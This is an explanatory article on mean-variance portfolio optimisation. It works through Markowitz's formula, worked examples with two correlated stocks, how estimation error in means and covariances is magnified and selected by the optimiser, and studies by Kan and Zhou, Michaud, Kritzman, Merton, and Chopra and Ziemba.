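# Mean-variance portfolio optimisation and estimation error: what generative models of returns can and cannot correct

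## The mean-variance problem and the inputs it needs

Mean-variance optimisation is a method for dividing money among investments. An investor supplies figures for each asset's expected average return, how much the returns vary and how closely they move together, and a calculation gives the mix with the best trade-off between return and risk. The economist Harry Markowitz introduced the method in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) and shared the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for his work on portfolio theory. Before Markowitz, investors diversified by rules of thumb, as Boyd, Johansson and colleagues recount in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024). The investor Ben Graham, for example, advised owning between ten and about thirty different securities.

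Limited computing power held the method back for a long time. Solving a problem with 100 assets took 33 minutes on an IBM 7090 in 1963 and now takes microseconds. Boyd and colleagues call mean-variance optimisation the dominant quantitative method in practice, while Palomar writes in *Portfolio Optimization* that most practitioners either combine the plain version with heuristics or avoid it. The two accounts are compatible because Boyd and colleagues also count heavily modified versions as Markowitz's method.

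Practitioners modify mean-variance optimisation largely because of its inputs. The formula requires the true averages, variances and covariances of future returns, which nobody knows. Investors estimate them from past returns, and errors in the estimates affect the portfolio. Researchers have spent decades trying to reduce the effect of these errors, recently with generative models, which learn from past returns and produce artificial ones.

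### Returns, risk and correlation

An asset's excess return is its return minus the risk-free rate, the interest on a safe asset such as a short-term government bill. A stock that gains 9% in a year when bills pay 3% has an excess return of 6%. An asset's expected excess return is the mean of the probability distribution from which its yearly excess returns are drawn, and it generally differs from the average of the years on record. For N assets, the expected return vector μ lists the N true means.

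Variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, measures how widely a return swings. Its square root is the standard deviation, which investors call volatility. The covariance of two assets' returns is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if the returns tend to be above or below their means together. Dividing it by the product of the two volatilities gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The covariance matrix Σ is a table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For 100 assets, mean-variance optimisation needs 100 expected returns and 5,050 distinct variances and covariances.

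A portfolio is a list of weights w, the fractions of the investor's wealth in each asset. A negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows an asset and sells it. The portfolio's expected excess return is w′μ, the weighted sum of the assets' expected excess returns, and its variance is w′Σw, which depends on the covariance of every pair of assets. The Sharpe ratio is the expected excess return divided by the volatility (the square root of the variance), so a portfolio with 6% expected excess return and 20% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3.

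### From Markowitz's rule to a formula

Markowitz began by rejecting the rule that investors should maximise expected return. Anyone who followed it would put everything into the asset with the highest expected return and would never prefer a diversified portfolio. He also argued that returns are too intercorrelated for the law of large numbers to average the risk away when investors spread money over many high-return assets. Sixty railway securities, for example, are poorly diversified because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. An investor should therefore consider covariances as well as the number of holdings, and choose a portfolio with the least variance for its expected return.

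Markowitz worked this out geometrically for three and four securities, with no short sales and all the money invested. Later authors usually put the trade-off into one objective. In the version that Kan and Zhou use in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (2005), the investor may sell short and may keep any part of the money in the riskless asset, and chooses w to maximise

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw.

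The number γ (gamma) is the investor's risk aversion, the price put on variance. With γ = 3, a portfolio with 20% volatility carries a penalty of 1.5 × 0.04, or 6 percentage points a year. An investor with that γ who put everything into a stock with a 6% expected excess return and 20% volatility would be no better off than with bills. The objective is thus a certainty equivalent: the riskless excess return that the investor would value as highly as the portfolio. (Boyd and colleagues write the penalty without the half, so the same investor has half the γ in their notation.)

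To find the best weights, suppose the investor adds a little of asset i. Expected return rises at the rate μᵢ, and the penalty rises at γ times the i-th entry of Σw, the covariance of asset i with the whole portfolio. As long as the two rates differ, the investor can gain by buying or selling a little more. At the optimum they are equal for every asset, so μ = γΣw. Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives

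w* = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ.

If no combination of the risky assets is riskless, the objective curves downwards in every direction and w* is its only maximiser. Risk aversion γ affects the overall size of the holdings but not their proportions. At w*, the objective equals θ²/(2γ), where θ = √(μ′Σ⁻¹μ) is the highest Sharpe ratio the assets allow.

Variance counts a surprising gain as heavily as a surprising loss, which is odd for a measure of risk. Boyd and colleagues accept this criticism but think it matters little in practice. If returns follow a normal distribution and the investor has exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion, the mean-variance portfolio is exactly the one that maximises expected utility. Markowitz and a co-author argued in 1979 that the mean-variance portfolio is a good approximation to that optimum under much wider conditions.

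Some investors want only the lowest risk while staying fully invested. They minimise w′Σw with the weights adding up to 1. At the minimum every asset must have the same covariance with the portfolio, since otherwise moving money from an asset with a higher covariance to one with a lower would cut the variance. Σw is then proportional to **1**, a column of ones, and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the minimum-variance portfolio, which Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, states as

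w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**).

This portfolio does not depend on the expected return vector. *Statistical inference for the EU portfolio in high dimensions* (2020) describes it as the portfolio of an investor with infinite risk aversion γ. That is true only if the investor must be fully invested in risky assets. An infinitely risk-averse investor who could hold bills would hold only bills.

### Two similar stocks

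Suppose an investor with γ = 3 divides money between bills and two stocks, A and B. Each stock has 20% volatility and a true expected excess return of 6% a year, and their correlation is 0.95, as it might be for two close competitors. Each variance is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038. The stocks have the same expected return and variance, so their weights must be equal, and the condition μ = γΣw becomes 0.06 = 3 × (0.04 + 0.038) × w. Each weight is about 0.256, which leaves 49% of the money in bills.

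This portfolio has an expected excess return of 3.1%, a volatility of 10.1% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.304. Each stock alone has a Sharpe ratio of 0.300, so diversification adds almost nothing to the ratio at this correlation. The minimum-variance portfolio is half A and half B, with a volatility of 19.7%.

Had the stocks been uncorrelated, inverting Σ would have meant dividing each expected return by its own variance, and the weights would have been 0.06/(3 × 0.04) = 0.5 each. Correlation makes the inverse harder to read. Stevens (1997), in *On the Inverse of the Covariance Matrix in Portfolio Analysis*, found a way to put it in words. For each asset, find the combination of the other assets that tracks it most closely, which is its best hedge. The optimal holding is then

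(expected excess return beyond that of the hedge) / (γ × variance that the hedge cannot remove).

The best hedge for stock A is 0.95 of stock B. The hedge has an expected excess return of 5.7%, which leaves 0.3% of A's 6%. The variance it cannot remove is 0.04 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0039. Dividing 0.003 by 3 × 0.0039 again gives a holding of 0.256. Estimated weights are unstable because the holding is one small remainder divided by another, and the 0.3% is the difference between two figures about twenty times its size.

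### Principal components

An investor can do the same arithmetic with combinations of stocks instead of individual ones. Crawford (2023), in *Principal Components*, defines the first principal component as the combination with the largest variance among all those whose squared weights add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as assets. Their weights are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying one of these vectors by Σ only rescales it, and the scaling factor, the eigenvalue, is the component's variance.

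For A and B, the components are the sum and the difference of the two stocks. News that moves both stocks the same way counts twice in the sum and cancels in the difference.

| Component | Weight in A | Weight in B | Variance (eigenvalue) | Volatility | 1 / eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.078 | 27.9% | 12.8 |
| Difference | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.002 | 4.5% | 500 |

Real markets show a similar pattern. *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise* treats each eigenvector as a portfolio and its eigenvalue as a measure of that portfolio's risk. In the stock data of *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), the first component has roughly equal weights on all the stocks and resembles the whole market. The second consists mostly of energy companies.

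Inverting Σ leaves the components unchanged and replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal. The optimal holding of a component is therefore its expected excess return divided by the product of γ and its eigenvalue. One percentage point of expected return on the difference between A and B would justify a position 39 times as large as one percentage point on their sum.

*Kendall Correlation Coefficients for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) states as a general rule that Markowitz's method assigns large weight to the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. For mean-variance weights, this rule needs a qualification, because a component with no expected return receives no weight, however small its variance. The difference between A and B is such a component because the two stocks have exactly the same expected return. However, an investor who has to estimate the two returns will almost never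 get equal estimates.

### From true values to estimates

Markowitz divided portfolio selection into two stages: forming beliefs about future returns, and choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs. He analysed only the second. For the first, he suggested taking the means and covariances from some past period as tentative estimates and using experienced judgement to adjust them, but he admitted to having read "only the first page of the first chapter" on the subject.

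The usual practice is to compute the sample mean of each asset's excess returns and the sample covariance matrix from T past periods. Both are estimators, rules that turn data into a guess at an unknown quantity. A different stretch of history would have produced a different guess, so statisticians judge an estimator by how it behaves across all the samples that might have occurred. Its bias is the gap between its average guess and the truth, and its variance is the spread of the guesses around their average. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Someone who sets every stock's expected excess return at 6% without looking at any data has zero variance and possibly a large bias. The sample mean has no bias but often has a large variance.

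Unbiased inputs can still produce biased portfolio weights. A sample covariance matrix that divides the summed products of deviations by T is slightly too small on average, and dividing by T − 1 corrects this. But the portfolio formula uses the inverse of the matrix, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. Kan and Zhou show that for independent, normally distributed returns, the weights estimated with divisor T average T/(T − N − 2) times the true ones. For N = 10 assets and T = 60 months of data, that factor is 1.25, so positions are on average a quarter too large. Dividing by T − 1 only lowers the factor to 1.23. Dividing by T − N − 2 removes the bias in the weights but leaves the covariance matrix biased.

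A portfolio that comes from putting sample estimates into the optimal formula as if they were the true values is a plug-in portfolio. Writing estimates with a hat, it is

ŵ = (1/γ) Σ̂⁻¹μ̂,

and it requires more periods than assets, because otherwise the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. With unlimited data from an unchanging market the plug-in approach would be right. Hu proves for three common versions of the problem that the sample solution converges to the true one, with an error in the optimal value that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving that error takes four times the data. Estimation error, the gap between an estimate and the truth that comes from having a finite sample, is what remains in the meantime.

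To put a cost on it, Kan and Zhou compute the mean-variance objective for both w* and ŵ, using the true μ and Σ each time, and call the shortfall the loss. Completing the square shows that

loss = (γ/2) (ŵ − w*)′Σ(ŵ − w*),

which is half of γ times the variance of the difference between the portfolio held and the best one. Suppose the investor in A and B holds half of each instead of 0.26 of each. The certainty equivalent falls from 1.54% a year to 0.15%, a loss of 1.39 percentage points. The Sharpe ratio stays at 0.304, because it ignores how much of the money is at risk, and for that reason Kan and Zhou doubt that it is an adequate measure of performance here.

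The expected loss is the average loss over all possible samples. Like squared error, it has two parts, one from the bias of the weights and one from their variance, so a biased rule can have a lower expected loss than an unbiased one.

All of this refers to out-of-sample performance, meaning performance on data that was not used to estimate, train or choose anything. In-sample performance is measured on the same data that produced the weights. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (2015) defines the difference precisely for variance. Both calculations use the same weights, but the in-sample figure combines them with the estimated covariance matrix and the out-of-sample figure with the true one. Outside a simulation the true matrix is unknown, so researchers use later returns in its place. They cannot use the in-sample figure instead, because the plug-in portfolio maximises the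 in-sample objective by construction and therefore does at least as well on that data as every other portfolio, including the truly optimal one.

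## How the optimiser magnifies and selects errors

Estimation error has two effects on a plug-in portfolio, and writers often call both error maximisation without distinguishing them. Magnification turns a small error in an expected return into large errors in the weights. Selection tilts the weights towards assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, so the portfolio looks better than it is.

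### A one-point error

Stocks A and B from the earlier example each have a true expected excess return of 6%. The investor knows the covariance matrix but misjudges A's expected return by one percentage point. The table gives the plug-in weights for γ = 3. The apparent certainty equivalent uses the investor's estimates, and the realised one uses the true expected returns.

| Estimate for A | Weight in A | Weight in B | Apparent certainty equivalent | Realised certainty equivalent |
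|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.60 | 1.07 | 1.71% | 1.11% |
| 6% (correct) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| 7% | 1.11 | −0.56 | 2.22% | 1.11% |

Raising A's estimated excess return from 6% to 7% takes the investor from equal holdings to a large bet on A, partly funded by selling B short. In Stevens's version of the formula, this happens because the best hedge for A still has an expected excess return of 5.7%, so the part of A's expected return beyond the hedge rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. Increasing the estimate by a sixth therefore more than quadruples the holding in A.

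Errors of this size are common. The return on A minus the return on B has a volatility of 6.3% a year, so its average over 30 years has a standard error (the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean) of 6.3/√30, or about 1.15 points. If returns are normal, the estimated gap between the two stocks' mean returns would be wrong by a point or more in nearly four in ten 30-year histories.

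The formula's large reaction would be correct if A really had an expected excess return of 7%, since the right weights would then be 1.11 and −0.56. But the formula gives the same weights when the 7% is only a guess.

Best and Grauer (1991) studied this sensitivity in general. If the weights only have to add up to 1, a small change in one asset's mean can greatly alter the portfolio's weights, expected return and variance. The size of the effect depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and on the ratio of the largest to the smallest, which is 39 for A and B. When they also ruled out short sales, the weights were still extremely sensitive. A surprisingly small rise in one asset's mean drove half the securities out of the portfolio but hardly changed its expected return and risk. Later critics of the idea of error maximisation relied on much the same observation.

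### Selection and the optimizer's curse

The table also shows that the portfolio looks better than the true optimum whether the investor overestimates or underestimates A. An investor who underestimates A sells it short and buys B, which looks profitable on the mistaken estimates. Averaged over the two errors, the apparent certainty equivalent is 1.97%, 0.43 points above the true optimum, while the realised one is 0.43 points below it.

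An optimiser can select errors even when the assets are uncorrelated and no matrix is inverted. Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, gives an example of two securities with true means of 1% a month and estimated means of 1.4% and 0.4%. For a portfolio split equally between them, the errors largely cancel and the estimate is off by 0.1 percentage points. An investor who picks the security with the higher estimate expects 1.4% and is off by 0.4 percentage points. Likewise, an investor who minimises variance will overweight securities whose estimated volatility is too low.

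Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the paper of that name by Smith and Winkler (2006). The paper showed that someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate is right on average for an alternative fixed in advance, but too high on average for one chosen because its estimate was high.

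Their simplest case has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero and an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. When the alternatives truly differ, the best one often wins on merit, which reduces the disappointment, but only slowly. With true values one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction.

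A portfolio optimiser weights many assets instead of choosing only one, but the same bias appears, and for mean-variance portfolios its size can be calculated exactly.

### Apparent and realised utility

Suppose that the investor knows Σ and estimates only the means, from T independent periods of normally distributed returns on N assets. The estimate is μ̂ = μ + e, where the error e averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ/T. The plug-in weights are ŵ = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ̂. Putting ŵ and μ̂ into the mean-variance objective gives the apparent utility, the certainty equivalent that the investor expects:

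apparent utility = μ̂′Σ⁻¹μ̂ / (2γ).

Expanding the numerator gives θ² + 2μ′Σ⁻¹e + e′Σ⁻¹e, where θ is the highest true Sharpe ratio per period. The middle term averages zero. The last term is a sum over the N principal components, in which each component contributes the squared error in its mean divided by its variance. A component's mean has an error variance equal to the component's own variance divided by T, so each contribution averages 1/T and the sum averages N/T. Hence

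expected apparent utility = (θ² + N/T) / (2γ).

Realised utility uses the same weights with the true means. The portfolio's true expected return, ŵ′μ, averages θ²/γ, which is exactly the expected return of the best portfolio. The variance penalty, (γ/2) ŵ′Σŵ, works out to μ̂′Σ⁻¹μ̂/(2γ) and so averages (θ² + N/T)/(2γ). Subtracting the penalty from the return gives the result of Kan and Zhou:

expected realised utility = (θ² − N/T) / (2γ).

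The best portfolio's utility, θ²/(2γ), lies halfway between the average utility the investor expects and the average utility the estimated portfolio delivers. Estimation error adds bets that earn nothing on average, and their variance lowers utility by N/(2γT). But the investor expects these bets to add N/(γT) to return on average, because each one follows an estimation error.

With 25 assets, 120 months of data, γ = 3 and a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be excellent, the squared monthly Sharpe ratio θ² is 1/12, or 0.083. The noise term N/T is 25/120, or 0.208, which is two and a half times the signal θ².

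| | Annual Sharpe ratio | Certainty equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 1.87 | 58% |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 17% |
| Realised | 0.53 | −25% |

The apparent and realised Sharpe ratios here are approximate because they come from average returns and average variances. The realised portfolio still has a positive expected return, but its volatility is 62% a year instead of the optimal 33%. Smaller holdings in the same proportions would beat bills, but at the size the formula recommends, the investor would do better holding only bills. The loss in any one sample follows a chi-squared distribution with 25 degrees of freedom, divided by 2γT. Fewer than one ten-year history in 200 would leave this investor better off than with bills, so the poor average result is not due to a few terrible samples.

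Realised utility reaches zero when θ² = N/T. Here that takes 300 months (25 years) of data from an unchanging market, and even then the investor does no better than by holding bills. This shortfall is hard to detect from the apparent Sharpe ratio, because ten years of data would produce an apparent annual ratio of about 1.6 even if all 25 assets had expected excess returns of zero.

### When the covariances are estimates too

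In practice, investors must also estimate Σ, and errors in Σ magnify the effect of errors in the means. An estimated inverse matrix makes positions too large on average, as the bias factor T/(T − N − 2) showed, and adds noise to how the optimiser responds to errors in the means. Under Kan and Zhou's full formula, the loss term from the means more than doubles in the example, and the realised certainty equivalent falls from −25% to −82% a year. Break-even rises from 300 months to about 403. The apparent Sharpe ratio rises to about 2.1 even though the portfolio performs worse.

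Kan and Zhou split the expected loss into its sources, as a percentage of the best portfolio's certainty equivalent. A loss above 100% means that the investor would do better in bills. These are their figures for 25 assets with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, or about 0.7 a year:

| Months of data | Error in means alone | Error in covariances alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 521% | 56% | 592% | 1,168% |
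| 240 | 260% | 17% | 111% | 388% |
| 480 | 130% | 7% | 24% | 161% |

Earlier researchers often treated error in the covariance matrix as minor and assumed Σ was known. That is a fair approximation with 480 months of data, but with 120 months it leaves out more than half the loss from estimation error. Most of the omitted loss comes from the interaction between errors in the estimated means and errors in the covariance matrix.

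The table assumes a Sharpe ratio, but Kan and Zhou also set the true means and covariances equal to sample estimates from actual stock portfolios. For ten portfolios of New York Stock Exchange shares grouped by company size, the best certainty equivalent was 0.42% a month. The plug-in portfolio averaged −1.53% a month with ten years of data and was still just below zero with 35 years. For 25 portfolios grouped by size and by the ratio of book value to market value, the best certainty equivalent was 1.98% a month, but the plug-in portfolio averaged −6.54% with ten years of data and needed between 25 and 30 years to beat bills. These calibrations probably overstate the plug-in portfolio's performance, since the highest Sharpe ratio computed from sample estimates is biased upwards.

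Bai, Liu and Wong (2016), in *Making Markowitz's Portfolio Optimization Theory Practically Useful*, prove that when the number of assets is large, an investor who maximises return at a fixed level of risk will overstate the optimal return by a factor of 1/√(1 − N/T). For 25 assets and 120 months, the overstatement is 12%, far less than in the example. Kan and Zhou's formula gives nearly the same factor when θ² is very large compared with N/T, a case in which errors in the means hardly matter. The 12% is therefore best read as the part of the overstatement that comes from errors in the covariance matrix.

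### What simulations found

Researchers had found this problem by simulation long before anyone had these formulas. The method is to choose true means and covariances, draw an artificial return history from them, optimise on that history and score the resulting weights with the true values. In 1980 J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie reported that the efficient frontier computed from sample estimates, the curve of best available combinations of risk and return, varied wildly from one artificial history to the next. The portfolios on it also did worse on average than those on the true frontier. Jobson and Korkie's 1981 study found that equal weighting dominated the unconstrained optimised portfolios, according to the summary in *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007).

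Michaud and Michaud used the same design with twenty large American stocks, simulating 120 months of returns at a time, but ruled out short sales. Some of the simulated frontiers covered only about half the original frontier's range of risk, and others covered much more. No portfolio in the upper half of the original frontier held more than seven of the twenty stocks, and the one with the highest expected return held a single stock.

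The description of mean-variance optimisers as "estimation-error maximizers" comes from Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, who offered it as a reason why so many practitioners ignored them. He still thought the method better than many ad hoc techniques at combining a client's constraints with the available information, provided that the user adjusted the inputs and imposed sensible limits. Michaud (1998), in *Efficient Asset Management*, more bluntly described the result as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". This describes magnification well but leaves out selection, which makes the resulting portfolio look attractive.

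Broadie's simulations measure the two effects separately by comparing three frontiers. The true frontier is calculated from the true parameters. The estimated frontier, which is the one the investor sees, is calculated from the estimated parameters. The actual frontier takes the portfolios on the estimated frontier and evaluates them with the true parameters. The gap between the true and actual frontiers is the loss, and the gap between the actual and estimated frontiers is the optimism.

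In Broadie's main example, five securities have true means between 0.6% and 2.2% a month, volatilities of 8% to 10% and correlations of 0.3. In one simulated history of 24 months, the third security's estimated mean was 4.2% a month, while its true mean was 1.4%. The portfolio with the highest estimated return consisted entirely of that security, and it had the lowest expected return of any portfolio on the actual frontier.

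Over 10,000 such histories, an investor with γ = 6 should have expected to earn 1.72% a month. The typical error in that figure was 0.37 points with two years of data and 0.22 points with ten. Estimation error affected the minimum-variance portfolio much less. Its volatility differed from the true minimum of 5.88% by about 0.5 points with two years of data and by 0.12 points with ten.

To measure the optimism, Broadie gave the investor 48 months of data and an unspecified method that moved every estimated mean halfway to its true value. With γ = 2 and five securities, the estimated portfolio return still exceeded the actual one by 4.7 percentage points a year. With 40 securities the excess was 10.6 points, in a market where no security had a true expected return above 26.4%. In Kan and Zhou's setting, the excess would have grown eightfold, because it is proportional to the number of securities.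 Broadie's investor could not borrow or sell short, which limits how much they can invest because of any one error.

Longer histories shrink all these gaps as long as the true means stay constant. In *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil repeated the comparison of frontiers using simulated returns whose means drifted over time as the averages in real sector data had. The gap between the portfolio based on estimates and the optimal one remained at every sample size they tried. Histories of intermediate length gave the best portfolios, because adding older returns eventually made the estimates worse. A useful history of the 300 or 403 months that the formulas require may therefore be unobtainable.

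### Do the wrong weights matter?

In 2006 the investment researcher Mark Kritzman argued in "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?" that the charge that optimisers magnify estimation errors was hype. He used two examples: an allocation among eight countries' stock indices with nearly identical returns, and one among four indices with very different estimates. The chapter *Error Maximization* in a later book he co-wrote, *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, restates the argument. When assets have similar expected returns and risk, small errors can badly distort the weights, but the resulting portfolio has almost the same distribution of returns as the correct one. The book acknowledges that optimisers favour overestimated assets but still calls optimisation "reasonably robust" for dividing money among asset classes.

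Michaud (2019), in a *Comment on* Kritzman's article, answered with a simulation that treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, drew artificial histories of 60 months and optimised on each. In the eight-country case, at the middle of three levels of risk aversion, perfect knowledge gave an annual utility of 3.3, equal weighting 3.0 and the optimised portfolios 1.3 on average. The corresponding Sharpe ratios were 0.37, 0.35 and 0.30. The optimised portfolios also did worse than equal weighting at the other two levels. In the four-index case, they did about as well as equal weighting. Michaud has a commercial interest in the dispute, since his firm holds the licence for a patented alternative to the standard method. But the design is a fair test, and it favours the optimiser in one respect, because the simulated market never changes.

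Kritzman's argument requires assets that move together closely, as well as having similar expected returns and volatilities. Suppose an investor in stocks A and B must be fully invested and cannot sell short. The worst possible mistake is to put everything into one stock instead of half into each. At a correlation of 0.95, this lowers the certainty equivalent by only 0.15 points a year, so even the largest possible error in the weights barely matters, as Best and Grauer found for their portfolios without short sales. At a correlation of 0.5, the same mistake lowers it by 1.5 points, because the investor gives up more diversification. National stock markets often do not move together closely, which probably explains why Michaud found a substantial loss in an example that Kritzman had chosen as harmless.

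When short sales are allowed, an error in expected returns causes a larger loss if the stocks are similar, because the investor can borrow and sell short to build a large position on a small difference in expected returns that isn't real. For an error e in the means, the loss is e′Σ⁻¹e/(2γ). With a one-point error in A's expected return, the loss is 0.43 points a year at a correlation of 0.95 and only 0.04 if the stocks are uncorrelated.

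When means are estimated from past returns, however, the similarity of the assets does not affect the average loss. The difference between similar assets' returns is less volatile, so a sample of a given length measures its mean more precisely, which exactly offsets the portfolio's greater sensitivity to errors in that mean. The expected loss is N/(2γT) whatever the correlations. For two stocks and 30 years of data it is 1.11 points a year, whether the companies are close competitors or unrelated. An analyst's forecasts may not have this offset. If an analyst forecasts A and B separately and is typically a point off on each, with unrelated errors, the forecast of the difference is no more precise when the stocks are similar, so the expected loss can be large when they are nearly identical.

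Kritzman's conclusion is therefore safest for an investor with a few asset classes, a long record and no short positions. It also holds when short positions are allowed, if N/T is small compared with θ². Michaud's own test was far from meeting that condition. His simulated investors had 60 months of data, but with eight assets and a best annual Sharpe ratio of 0.37, an unconstrained investor who knew the covariance matrix would need about 700 months to do as well as holding bills.

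## Why expected returns and covariances fail in different ways

An investor who wants more data can go further back in time or record prices more often over the same years. Switching from monthly to daily prices gives about 21 times as many returns. The extra returns make estimates of variances and covariances much more accurate, but they do not improve estimates of expected returns.

### Only more years improve an average

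Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved this for a simple model of stock prices. Suppose an investor has Y years of prices and cuts the record into n equal intervals of Δ = Y/n years. The logarithmic return over an interval is the log of the final price divided by the starting price, with dividends reinvested. In the model it equals

mΔ + σ√Δ ε,

where m is the mean log return per year, σ is the annual volatility and ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

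To estimate m, the investor adds up the n returns and divides by Y. But the log returns of successive intervals add up to the log return over the whole record, so every price except the first and the last cancels out. Ten annual returns and 2,520 daily returns from the same decade give exactly the same estimate. Its variance is n × σ²Δ/Y² = σ²/Y, and therefore

standard error of the mean = σ/√Y.

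With 20% annual volatility, the standard error of the estimated mean annual return is 6.3 percentage points after 10 years and 3.7 after 30. Reducing it to one point takes 400 years of data. If a stock's true expected excess return is 6% a year, its average return will still fall below that of Treasury bills in about one ten-year period in six. After 30 years, a 95% confidence interval centred on the true 6% would run from about −1% to 13%.

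Variance behaves differently because squared returns do not cancel. The investor estimates it by adding up the squared returns and dividing by the number of years. A price that rises by 1% and falls back contributes nothing to the sum of returns but adds twice to the sum of squares. By Merton's formula, the variance of this estimate is about 2σ⁴/n, so its relative error is about √(2/n) and depends on the number of observations, n. The investor also does not need to know the mean. If the mean is 10% a year and the true variance is 0.04, ignoring the mean raises the expected estimate from daily data only to 0.04003.

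These are the standard errors for ten years of data on an asset with 20% volatility:

| Prices recorded | Returns | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Monthly | 120 | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Daily | 2,520 | 6.3 points | 0.3 points |

In theory, sampling returns often enough would reveal the variance perfectly, but Merton warned that another error takes over long before that. A stock's closing price comes from its last trade, which may have happened an hour or more before the close. This hardly matters over a week, but over a six-hour trading day one missing hour lowers the variance estimate by a sixth. The error is larger for a market index, which appears to move gradually because news reaches the recorded prices of different stocks at different times. For 1962 to 1978, Merton estimated that raw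 daily changes in the index captured only about 59% of its true variance. The same differences in timing distort the estimated covariance between two stocks.

If daily returns were free of such problems, using them would remove much of the loss reported earlier for 25 assets, ten years of data and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2. With monthly returns, the expected loss was 1,168% of the best portfolio's certainty equivalent. With daily returns from the same ten years, Kan and Zhou's formula gives 539%. Errors in the means alone cause a loss of 521% in both cases. Daily data therefore nearly eliminate the loss from errors in the covariance matrix, including their interaction with errors in the means, but the investor would still do far better in bills.

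### What each kind of error costs

An input that is hard to estimate may still do little harm, so it helps to compare errors of equal size. Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba did this in "The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice" (1993). They picked ten stocks at random from the Dow Jones index and treated the sample estimates from monthly returns in the 1980s as the true values. They then multiplied each input in one group (the means, the variances or the covariances) by 1 + kz, where z was a fresh standard normal draw and k ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. They optimised on the altered inputs, without short sales or Treasury bills, and measured the loss in certainty equivalent. After running each case 100 times, they concluded that errors in means did more than ten times as much damage as errors in variances and more than twenty times as much as errors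 in covariances.

Those multiples apply to an investor with moderate risk aversion. Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, repeated the experiment on the same data. The losses below are for 10% errors, as a percentage of the best portfolio's certainty equivalent:

| Risk aversion γ | Errors in means | Errors in variances | Errors in covariances | Means ÷ variances | Means ÷ covariances |
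|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 2.56% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 22 | 63 |
| 4 | 2.64% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 2.64% | 0.86% | 0.52% | 3 | 5 |

The multiples fall as risk aversion rises because this investor has to be fully invested in stocks. A very cautious investor then holds something close to the minimum-variance portfolio, which does not depend on the means. If the investor can hold bills and sell short freely, risk aversion changes only the size of the holdings, and Kan and Zhou's percentages are the same for every γ. The absolute harm still depends on γ. *Estimation Error in Mean Returns and the Mean-Variance Efficient Frontier* (Simaan, Simaan and Tang, 2017) finds that the harm from errors in means grows with risk tolerance and the number of assets and shrinks with the sample size, as N/(2γT) from the previous section also implies.

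Bengtsson argues that Chopra and Ziemba overstated the losses almost a hundredfold, because a cash equivalent should include the investor's starting wealth. The 2.64% loss in the middle row becomes 0.04% of wealth a month under that definition. Both figures describe the same loss, about half a percentage point a year, and the multiples do not change.

A more serious limitation is that real estimation errors differ in size. From ten years of monthly returns on 30 Dow companies, Bengtsson put the typical error at 61% for means, 7% for variances and 14% for covariances. The figure for variances looks too low, since Merton's formula gives √(2/120), or 13%. Even so, the means are several times less accurate than the variances, and losses grow roughly with the square of the error. In Bengtsson's simulations with 30 stocks, γ = 5 and no short sales, errors in means caused about 8 times the loss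 caused by errors in the whole covariance matrix when every input was off by 10%, and about 18 times the loss when the errors had his estimated sizes.

Allowing short sales narrowed the gap. When Bengtsson let each holding go as low as −10%, the loss from errors in means was only 1.6 times the loss from covariance errors at γ = 5, and at γ = 10 covariance errors caused the larger loss. He concluded that covariance errors can matter as much as errors in means.

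His design probably exaggerates this, because he disturbed every covariance independently. Suppose stocks A and B each have a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is 0.038. Raising the covariance by 10% without changing the variances implies an impossible correlation of 1.045 and gives some long-short portfolio a negative variance. An optimiser that can sell short will favour such a portfolio. A sample covariance matrix never has this defect, because its errors are linked across entries. Kan and Zhou's calculation uses such linked errors and allows unlimited short sales. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, errors in the means alone still cause about nine times as much loss as errors in the covariance matrix alone.

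### Too many assets for the data

The error in an estimated covariance matrix depends more on the number of assets than the accuracy of any single entry suggests. A matrix for 500 stocks has 125,250 distinct entries, while five years of daily data, about 1,250 days, contain 625,000 returns, or about five per entry.

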